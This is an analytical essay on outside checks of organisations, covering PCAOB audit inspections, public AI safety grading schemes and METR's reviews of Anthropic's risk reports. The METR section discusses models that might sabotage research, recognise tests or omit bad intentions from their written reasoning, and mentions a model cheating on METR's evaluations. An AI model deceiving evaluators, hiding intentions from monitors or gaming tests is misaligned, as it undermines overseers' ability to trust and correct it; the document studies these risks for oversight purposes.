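Inspectors produce the deficiency rates themselves, so the rates can't show whether inspection improves audits. Researchers have looked for outside evidence. Foreign auditors provided a useful comparison, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers foreign firms that audit companies listed in America, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let the inspectors in.

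In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections became possible, which makes it less likely that permanent differences between the countries explain the result. But countries didn't decide at random whether to allow inspections, so other changes at the same time could have contributed.

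Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found that foreign firms inspected by the PCAOB also improved their audits of clients with no American listing, even though the PCAOB does not inspect those audits. This suggests that the firms changed their general methods, not just their work on audits that might be inspected.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compared inspectors' findings between firms and over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm went on to report defective controls at more of its clients, and audit fees rose. At least some of the extra reports were justified, and not just a result of greater caution, because auditors issued more of them to clients whose accounts contained errors.

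Investors' behaviour supports the same conclusion. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used the fact that the new regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Share prices reacted more strongly to news about a company's profits once the regime covered the company, presumably because investors trusted the figures more.

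Together these studies are good evidence that inspection helps, but weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, because none of them assigned inspections at random. They also relied on indirect signs of audit quality, whereas the backcheckers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again.

### Leaked lists, paperwork and cost

As with Gujarat's backchecks, firms must not know in advance which audits the inspectors will examine. In January 2018 American authorities charged six people, including former PCAOB staff and former KPMG partners, over leaked inspection plans. KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections and had hired people from the PCAOB, one of whom brought a confidential list of planned inspections. KPMG staff used this list and later leaks to recheck the working papers of the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which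 also covered cheating in the firm's training exams.

A firm that knows which 64 of its 1,000 audits the inspectors will read can perfect the papers for those audits and neglect the other 936. Its deficiency rate would then look excellent but wouldn't measure the quality of its usual work. The shorter deadline for completing papers makes this harder, but not if the firm gets the list before the audit ends.

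Critics also say that inspection rewards box-ticking. Because inspectors judge an audit largely by its papers, a firm can improve its score by documenting the work better without doing it better. The improvements in the foreign studies suggest that inspection improves more than the documentation.

Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' quality control systems, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he would also use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients, which he said could allow more inspections. This might make better use of inspectors' time, but the aviation regulator made a similar choice when it relied on Boeing to identify which parts of the 737 MAX were new or dangerous. Random selection would still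 be important for finding out whether a firm's own assessments had missed something.

*PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping a rule that would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems. If inspectors do rely more on these systems, an outside evaluation would be more useful than before.

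The inspections are expensive. The PCAOB had revenue of $376.1 million in 2025 and reviewed more than 880 audits, including those of brokers, according to Accounting Today. Staff made up 76% of its operating costs, and more than half of that staff spending went to registering and inspecting firms. If the PCAOB's total spending was close to its revenue, staff costs for registration and inspection were around $160,000 or more per audit reviewed, excluding travel, technology and the time accounting firms spend answering questions.

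### The attempt to abolish the board

The PCAOB is independent of accounting firms but still vulnerable to politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the board and given the SEC a year to take over its work. Supporters expected savings. Williams, then the chair, warned that inspections could suffer for years and that agreements with foreign governments, which had taken a long time to negotiate, might collapse. The Senate parliamentarian stopped the proposal, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*, though lawmakers could revive it.

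The SEC has since changed the board without a new law. It replaced all but one of the members and cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, according to CFO Dive. An inspector whose leaders and budget depend on one agency can change quickly when that agency does, and the public can't see whether the inspector's findings have changed too. These changes don't prove that the inspectors have become more lenient, and a new administration may legitimately want a cheaper regulator.

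The board was still operating on 19 November 2026, when it approved a strategic plan running to 2030 and a budget for 2027, according to the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases*.

### What finance had before it had inspectors

Congress could set up the PCAOB within about a year because much of what the board needed already existed. Accounting standards specified how a company should record revenue from an unfinished contract, and auditing standards specified what evidence the auditor needed before accepting the figure. An inspector could therefore point to the rule an auditor had broken.

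An inspector of AI assessors would have few such rules. METR, for example, had no common standard for scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. An inspector could check that METR had followed its own method but would have no basis for calling another assessor deficient for using a different one. The first AI standards could simply require assessors to keep every output, grade and setting as working papers, and to state how they treated cheating and how many times they ran each test.

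Finance also had a licensed profession. American accountants must pass an exam and hold a state licence to sign audits, so an auditor who breaks the rules can lose a career as well as a client. Licensing did not stop Andersen's partners from breaking the rules, but it gave the PCAOB a large pool of people with similar training to hire as inspectors. The few people who can test advanced AI models may find their next job at a developer, and the KPMG case shows the risk when inspectors move to the firms they inspected.

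The third advantage was legal access. A company can't keep its shares on an American exchange without audited accounts, its auditor must register with the PCAOB, and a registered firm must give PCAOB inspectors its working papers. The inspectors still didn't get into China until 2022, two years after Congress passed a law threatening to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if China kept the inspectors out. AI assessors have mostly had to negotiate access with the developer. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas an accounting firm can contest a draft inspection report but can't veto it. Where no law requires an outside assessment, a developer can turn away any assessor that asks for as much access as PCAOB inspectors have.

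## Public safety grades for AI companies

Several groups grade AI companies on safety using public documents, sometimes supplemented by a questionnaire. They need no contract or inside access, so developers can't block the results. But they see only what companies choose to disclose and have to take most of it on trust. Their grades are also claims, and depend on rubrics, weights and individual graders much as test scores do.

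### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator in the risk assessment domain is whether outside experts verify a company's own safety evaluations.

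Seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, graded the domains that matched their expertise. Each reviewer gave every company one letter grade per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. Each letter corresponds to a number, such as 4.3 for an A+, 3.0 for a B, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

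| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
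| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. In the risk assessment domain, reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", although METR had by then examined non-public evidence behind some of Anthropic's risk reports.

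### How little it takes to change a letter

The institute rounds scores down to set its published letter grades, so Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ even though it is only 0.04 below a B-. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would get a higher grade. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-, which would leave Mistral as the only failure. Neither rule is wrong, but the headlines that no company beat a C+ and that three failed both depend on rounding down. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in the text.

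A single reviewer can also affect close results. If one of five reviewers in a domain raises a company's grade by one step, usually 0.3 points, the domain score rises by 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 and the overall score by 0.06 / 6 = 0.01. That equals the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and two such changes would lift OpenAI to a C+. Large gaps are much less sensitive to one reviewer, and no plausible change in one reviewer's grades would put Mistral ahead of Google DeepMind.

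Because all six domains count equally, an indicator's influence depends on how many others share its domain. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so if a reviewer weights indicators equally within each domain, each existential safety indicator has 2.5 times the influence of an information sharing indicator. Doubling the weight of existential safety would lower Anthropic's score to about 2.5 and OpenAI's to about 2.2, but their grades would remain C+ and C.

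Weights within a domain can matter more, and reviewers chose their own. The panel thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops former staff from speaking ill of it. Two reviewers could agree on all the facts, give the policy a B and the company's record an F, and still reach overall grades 1.5 points apart. A reviewer who gave the policy three-quarters of the weight would arrive at 2.25, a C, while one who gave the record three-quarters would arrive at 0.75, a D-.

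Comparisons between editions need the same caution. The 2026 edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI's fall of 0.02 points, from a C+ to a C, could reflect either change rather than a decline in its practices. The military indicator also involves a value judgement. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the panel's criticism of defence work is not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe.

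### One criterion in SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, grades companies only on their safety frameworks, the policies in which they explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Its first ratings, in 2024, also covered research papers and system cards, and used a five-point scale described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. SaferAI dropped these other documents partly because including them favoured companies that publish more.

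The newer method has 65 criteria, which SaferAI adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, a fixed weight and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The criteria fall into four dimensions that count equally. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and a second scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
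|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 5% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 16% |
| Total | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 16% |

The other six companies scored between 8% and 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%. These scores come from the paper, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy the paper assessed. SaferAI updated the ratings on its website in July 2026.

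One criterion in the risk treatment dimension is whether the framework provides for third parties to replicate the company's evaluations. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25%, the two highest scores, though both companies left such checks to their own discretion. On SaferAI's scale, 25% means "partially addressed with limited information" and 50% means "moderately addressed" with decent information. Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two isn't always sharp and that reasonable graders might disagree.

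If w is the criterion's share of its dimension, a new score changes the total by

(new score − old score) × w × 1/4.

Suppose w is 5%, close to what each criterion in this dimension would get under equal weights. A grader who read OpenAI's wording more generously and scored it 50% instead of 25% would raise the total by 25 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.3 points. OpenAI trails Anthropic by about 1 point, so it would stay second unless w were above 16%. Raising w from 5% to 20% without changing any scores would lower OpenAI's total by only about half a point, because 25% is below its average for risk treatment.

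A single disputed criterion therefore barely changes a company's total, but a consistently lenient or strict grader can shift it by several points. If a second grader gave OpenAI 25 points more on criteria that carry a fifth of the total weight, its total would rise from 33% to 38%. The ranking also depends on how the four dimensions are weighted. Anthropic leads only because of its risk governance score, and OpenAI would overtake it if that dimension's weight fell from 25% to below about 19%. If risk governance were excluded, G42, an Emirati technology company, would fall from third place to fifth.

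### The same companies under three schemes

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran an earlier scheme, AI Lab Watch, and last updated it in September 2025. It scored seven companies in seven categories, with fixed weights from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. Five companies appear in all three schemes. The last column below gives the July 2025 scores from a copy of AI Lab Watch (2025).

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
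|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |

All three schemes agree on which company is better in eight of the ten possible pairs among the five companies. AI Lab Watch differed on one of the other two pairs, putting Google DeepMind above OpenAI mainly because it gave credit for safety research and planning. SaferAI differed on the other, putting Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described its threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

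The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the schemes share material. SaferAI supplied the indicators and underlying evidence for the Future of Life Institute's safety frameworks domain. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. If SaferAI overlooked an important question about frameworks, the institute's reviewers may have overlooked it too.

The schemes agree much less on how good the companies are. The institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B- and SaferAI gave it 34%, although both used indicators from the same source. The panel graded a newer version of the policy, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because the panel's reviewers thought Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause development. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational, and few AI companies would score well against nuclear industry practices. An earlier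 comparison by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence used 42 policies from a British government document and found that the best company met up to 82% of them. Any one of these figures alone is little evidence of whether a company is safe enough.

Grading schemes can also give opposite verdicts on the same practice because they grade different things. The institute's panel judged what OpenAI had done and praised its "strong external testing", while SaferAI judged what OpenAI had promised to do and gave it 25% for third-party replication. Promises matter more for predicting whether a company will keep testing when a release date is close.

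### What to do about silence

Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their models from theft. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 5% for its preparation for extreme security, the highest score of the seven companies. Google has decades of experience defending its systems against hackers, so its real security may be much better than 5% suggests. Google DeepMind claims to have reached SL2, the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls this claim "totally credible", though it notes that the company offers no justification. It also judges SL2 inadequate to prevent misuse of current models. The 5% may therefore reflect a demanding standard as well as missing evidence.

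A grader who scores missing information as failure gives companies a reason to publish it, but may misstate the risk. Security counted for 12% of the AI Lab Watch total, so Google DeepMind's 5% security score contributed only 0.6 of its 21 points. If its actual security deserved about 59%, its total would equal Anthropic's, assuming Anthropic's security score was right.

Grading silent companies by best guess could be closer to the truth, but it protects those with something to hide. Suppose four companies deserve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for security, and a grader gives every silent company the average, 50%. The two weaker companies gain by staying silent, while the two stronger ones gain by disclosing. Once the stronger ones disclose, the grader should lower the guess for the rest to 30%. The company at 40% then gains by disclosing too, and the grader can infer that the last one is the weakest.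 This works only if disclosing does companies little harm and outsiders can verify what they disclose. Security details can help an attacker, and none of these graders can inspect a company's network, so a strong company may also stay silent.

The other two schemes avoid guessing. The Future of Life Institute leaves the protection of models from theft out of its indicators because companies disclose so little about it. This avoids unfair grades, but it also means that a serious weakness doesn't lower a company's grade. SaferAI grades the written commitment, and gave Google DeepMind 75% for describing the security it would need at each level of capability. Stelling and colleagues accept that this approach can underrate a company with strong practices and sparse documents, and overrate one that breaks its promises, but they argue that companies should document these practices publicly anyway.

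A grader could publish a range as well as a score. If Google DeepMind's security score could be anything from 0 to 100%, its AI Lab Watch total is between about 20% and 32%. On the same assumption, Anthropic's is between 27% and 39%. The ranges overlap, so the published evidence doesn't show which company was better overall. A company would still have a reason to disclose more, because a narrower range could show that it belongs near the top.

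Reviewers on the same panel can also treat missing evidence differently. Some of the institute's reviewers found too little evidence to judge how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The institute set no rule for such cases, so the reviewers' grades may differ partly because of how they treat missing evidence.

### Regrading the graders

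The companies don't pay for these grades, but the graders have interests of their own. SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework, then ranked it third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42 may deserve its place, but anyone who knows a rubric can help a company write a framework that scores well on it. One of the Future of Life Institute's ten indicators of information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company could oppose that statement and still be open about its risks.

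Two sources also contain plain errors. Stelling and colleagues cite four works to support their claim that companies respond to public evaluation, but one is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian teenagers. This is presumably a slip in the reference list, and it doesn't affect the scores. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an agency story, swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai in the Future of Life Institute's ranking.

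The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so readers can't tell how far its reviewers agreed. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F. SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so the published scores show only the consensus. To calculate kappa, an outsider would need the pre-discussion scores of at least two people who had graded the same criteria independently.

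The institute's description of its method doesn't mention a way for companies to contest a grade before publication. Companies can supply evidence through the survey, and SaferAI rescored the affected criteria when companies updated their frameworks during its study. When asked about its last place, Mistral told the AFP news agency that the index didn't suit its approach to developing models. The objection has some merit, because Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and one indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models and scored higher. Mistral also hadn't published the safety framework it promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, a failure unrelated to open models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey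 without getting a response.

A second panel could come close to regrading SaferAI's work because Stelling and colleagues publish the checklists, the weights, and the quotation and reasoning behind each of 780 scores. The new graders should receive the frameworks and checklists but not the old scores or reasoning, which would influence them. They could start with a random sample and check whether their scores tend to be higher or lower than the originals.

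Repeating the index would be harder. The institute publishes the evidence sheets its reviewers used, but a second panel would also need each reviewer's grades and weights, and rules for rounding and missing evidence. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a different result came from the companies' practices or the new reviewers' priorities. Another team would have to collect the evidence again, from the same period, to test how it was selected as well. The spreadsheet from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in which 15 researchers scored companies, is a simple model because anyone can enter different scores and see how the totals change.

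The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so even a perfect regrade wouldn't check the companies' statements.

### Whether grades change anything

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the clearest candidate for a change that the grades helped bring about. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Anthropic to publish its full policy, as OpenAI had done, and by the 2026 edition Anthropic had published one. The grade may have helped, but OpenAI's example was already public, and California passed a law protecting whistleblowers at AI developers between the two editions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but the institute links the recent increase in new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe.

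Other changes went against the graders' advice. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that in August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced its named safety councils with an unspecified "appropriate governance function" and made some danger thresholds vaguer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

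A grader could separate the effect of grades from other pressures by randomly choosing which of several equally useful recommendations to publish for each company, then checking whether companies adopted the published ones more often. Gujarat's reformers used randomization in a similar way to learn what worked, but nine companies would yield far less data than their 473 factories.

Grades may also discourage cooperation. After receiving a D in the previous edition of the index, xAI skipped the institute's survey for the first time in 2026.

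## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's *risk reports*, documents in which the company argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Public graders have to take most of what a company writes on trust, but METR read unreleased Anthropic material for each review. The dates below come from METR's *Updates* page.

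| Published | Risk under review | Models | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by the model | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by the model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Very low, but the report's own evidence didn't establish it |
| 20 October 2026 | Harmful behaviour that developers did not intend | Models as of 15 July 2026 | Low, with doubts about the method |
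| 5 November 2026 | Automated research | Models as of 15 July 2026 | Low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

In these reviews, METR regrades Anthropic's argument by scoring each step of the company's reasoning. Regrading can't improve poor evidence, but METR partly avoided this limit by adding results from its own tests of Anthropic's models.

### The answer that changed

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Anthropic's models might take harmful actions on their own, such as corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. They concluded that the risk of such actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report to practice for requirements it might later face under its own safety policy, and released it with one review by its own staff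 and another by METR.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of the staff review and sample data from its tests. METR then sent an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one.

One assumption concerned the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and people who read its reasoning will be reassured without good reason. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had hidden this, but it seems not to have looked closely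 enough until METR, which had the right to ask, did so.

METR also wanted to compare the written answers with what employees believed. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistency between that person's account and the checklist. One interview is a weak check, because if a fifth of the informed staff would have contradicted an answer, it had only a 20% chance of revealing this, compared with 89% for ten interviews. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

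An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised its report in response, and the published review lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main remaining concern was that Opus 4 might recognise a test, or pursue a bad aim, without writing anything about it.

METR raised the same doubt in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but found several of the supporting claims weak. It thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have made the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for unintended aims and behaviour, misleadingly good. METR had also noticed some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested it might have missed more.

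METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't cause obvious trouble, but weaker evidence about sabotage, since a model that competently sabotaged its developer's work would leave no incident to report.

### Sixteen employees and one question

The May 2026 review is the most instructive of the five because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

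METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument in two steps. The first is that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work needed for research in key fields, and was not close to doing so. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understands AI research best. The second is that this inability was enough to consider the risk low for the time being.

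Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. METR rated this a significant issue and the small number of respondents only a minor one. That ranking is right, because even if 1,600 employees had all ticked the lowest box, their average estimate could still have been 49%.

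A rough formula shows how much this leaves open. Let p be the chance that the model can fully automate research, and c the chance of a catastrophe if it can. Let a be the chance that a model which can't do this still speeds research up dramatically, and b the chance of a catastrophe in that case. Then

risk = p × c + (1 − p) × a × b.

The survey answers are consistent with p being either 1% or 49%. If c is 2%, the first term is 0.02% (1 in 5,000) when p is 1%, and about 1% when p is 49%, which few people would call very low for a catastrophe.

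Anthropic's argument also left out the second term. METR gave the example of AI systems that write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction of research. This isn't full automation, but it could still massively increase the pace of AI progress. As an invented example, if p is 1%, a is 10% and b is 1%, the second term is about 0.1%, five times the first, so ruling out full automation isn't enough.

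METR's reviewers raised another significant objection to the proxy, that Anthropic had assumed, without explicit argument, that dangerous automation would arrive in AI research before it did in fields such as biology or hacking. METR thought this was probably correct, but lacked the expertise to investigate it deeply.

### Following up on only the worrying answers

Eleven employees chose the lowest answer at first and five chose something else. Anthropic sent those five direct messages and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that an employee might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It rated the issue as minor and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it received only summaries of the exchanges.

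Selective follow-up can distort a survey even without any pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees believe the model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Three believers and three non-believers then give worrying answers. If the company contacts only those six, it corrects the three non-believers' answers but misses the fourth believer, whose mistaken answer looked reassuring. The survey ends with three worrying answers when there should be four. Contacting all 16, or a random sample of the people who gave each answer, would avoid this bias.

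One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic still wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR (2026) describes this as counting one missing response as a negative. Anthropic told METR that the employee "was clearly answering something different", which may be true but doesn't show what the employee believed about the actual threshold. METR proposed an accurate version, in which 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

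The public could not have discovered this. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 had disclosed the five original answers and the follow-ups, but the missing reply became known only through correspondence with METR.

METR also criticised the survey's wording. The title and opening line told employees that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy. The table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought both might nudge people towards answers that made the model look less capable. Its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity had also led it to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their work. It rated the reliance on such judgements a significant issue.

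For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or a blank where respondents could enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking measures that might show acceleration earlier, such as spending on AI research and improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

### How METR scores an argument

METR picks out the main claims in a risk report and scores each on three dimensions. *Adequacy of information* measures whether the developer explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that it could easily fill. *Analytical rigor* measures whether the developer's reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is open about how strong the evidence is. *Agreement* measures whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

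It then grades each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue casts meaningful doubt on a claim, though METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. These are the scores from the updated version of the May review, with METR's claims shortened.

| Claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
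|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
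| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR accepted the first and third claims but was uncertain about the second, which connects them. It thought Anthropic's conclusion was true but the argument for it was unsound. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's public record, since months of use had produced no credible report of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of science.

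METR wrote that on the original report's evidence alone, it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low. It would also have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have called some of the issues critical. The severity grades therefore reflect how much a flaw changes METR's final belief more than how bad the flaw is. For example, the survey's missing answer options were the same in February as in May, but METR would have judged them more harshly in February. Anyone comparing the number of critical issues in two reviews needs to know what other evidence METR had at the time of each.

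The outside evidence is good but has limits. Suppose that someone who had read only the survey put the chance that Opus 4.6 could automate research at 40%. Suppose also that a model with this ability would have produced a credible public report within a few months nine times out of ten. The absence of any report then lowers the chance to

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 6%.

That is a large drop, but 6% isn't very low, so with these invented figures, much of the reassurance would still have to come from METR's own test results.

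The public record also came too late to guide the release, because nobody outside Anthropic had yet spent months using the model when the company decided that the risk was acceptable. METR's agreement in May shows that the conclusion was probably right, but not that Anthropic had adequate grounds for it in February.

### Two versions of the same review

METR began the May review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared a non-public supplement to its report. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions of the review, one covering the report as it then stood and the other anticipating Anthropic's planned corrections. METR published both in May and recommended the original version to readers.

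The two versions differ by only two issues, one significant and one minor. METR dropped them because it expected Anthropic to disclose that one employee had not answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements in the survey question. Without that word, the report slightly overstated its result. The coarse answer options, the selective follow-ups and the missing argument about acceleration remained, because rewording the report couldn't fix a survey that people had already completed.

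Publishing the original matters because an assessor who reviews only the corrected text makes the developer's first attempt look better than it was. In October 2025, METR gave the number of issues in its earlier draft but did not publish that draft, so readers can't see everything Anthropic fixed. The PCAOB doesn't publish drafts of its inspection reports either.

### Vetoes and silent exits

METR and Anthropic had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the May documents before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. If Anthropic removed anything, METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic removed nothing, but it also had a general right to veto publication because the two sides were still trying out the process.

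An unused veto can still influence a reviewer who wants to keep working with the company that holds it. The severity of the published criticism suggests the veto had limited effect here. METR said it aimed to confine future publication reviews to redactions.

The absence of redactions is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence that it had never published, including the full survey, and so contained little to redact. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. In October 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had asked METR to judge its redactions publicly. METR found them reasonable and persuaded the company to summarise one redacted passage about how its models differed.

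Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which was another useful limit on Anthropic's power. If Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders could have asked what had happened to the review.

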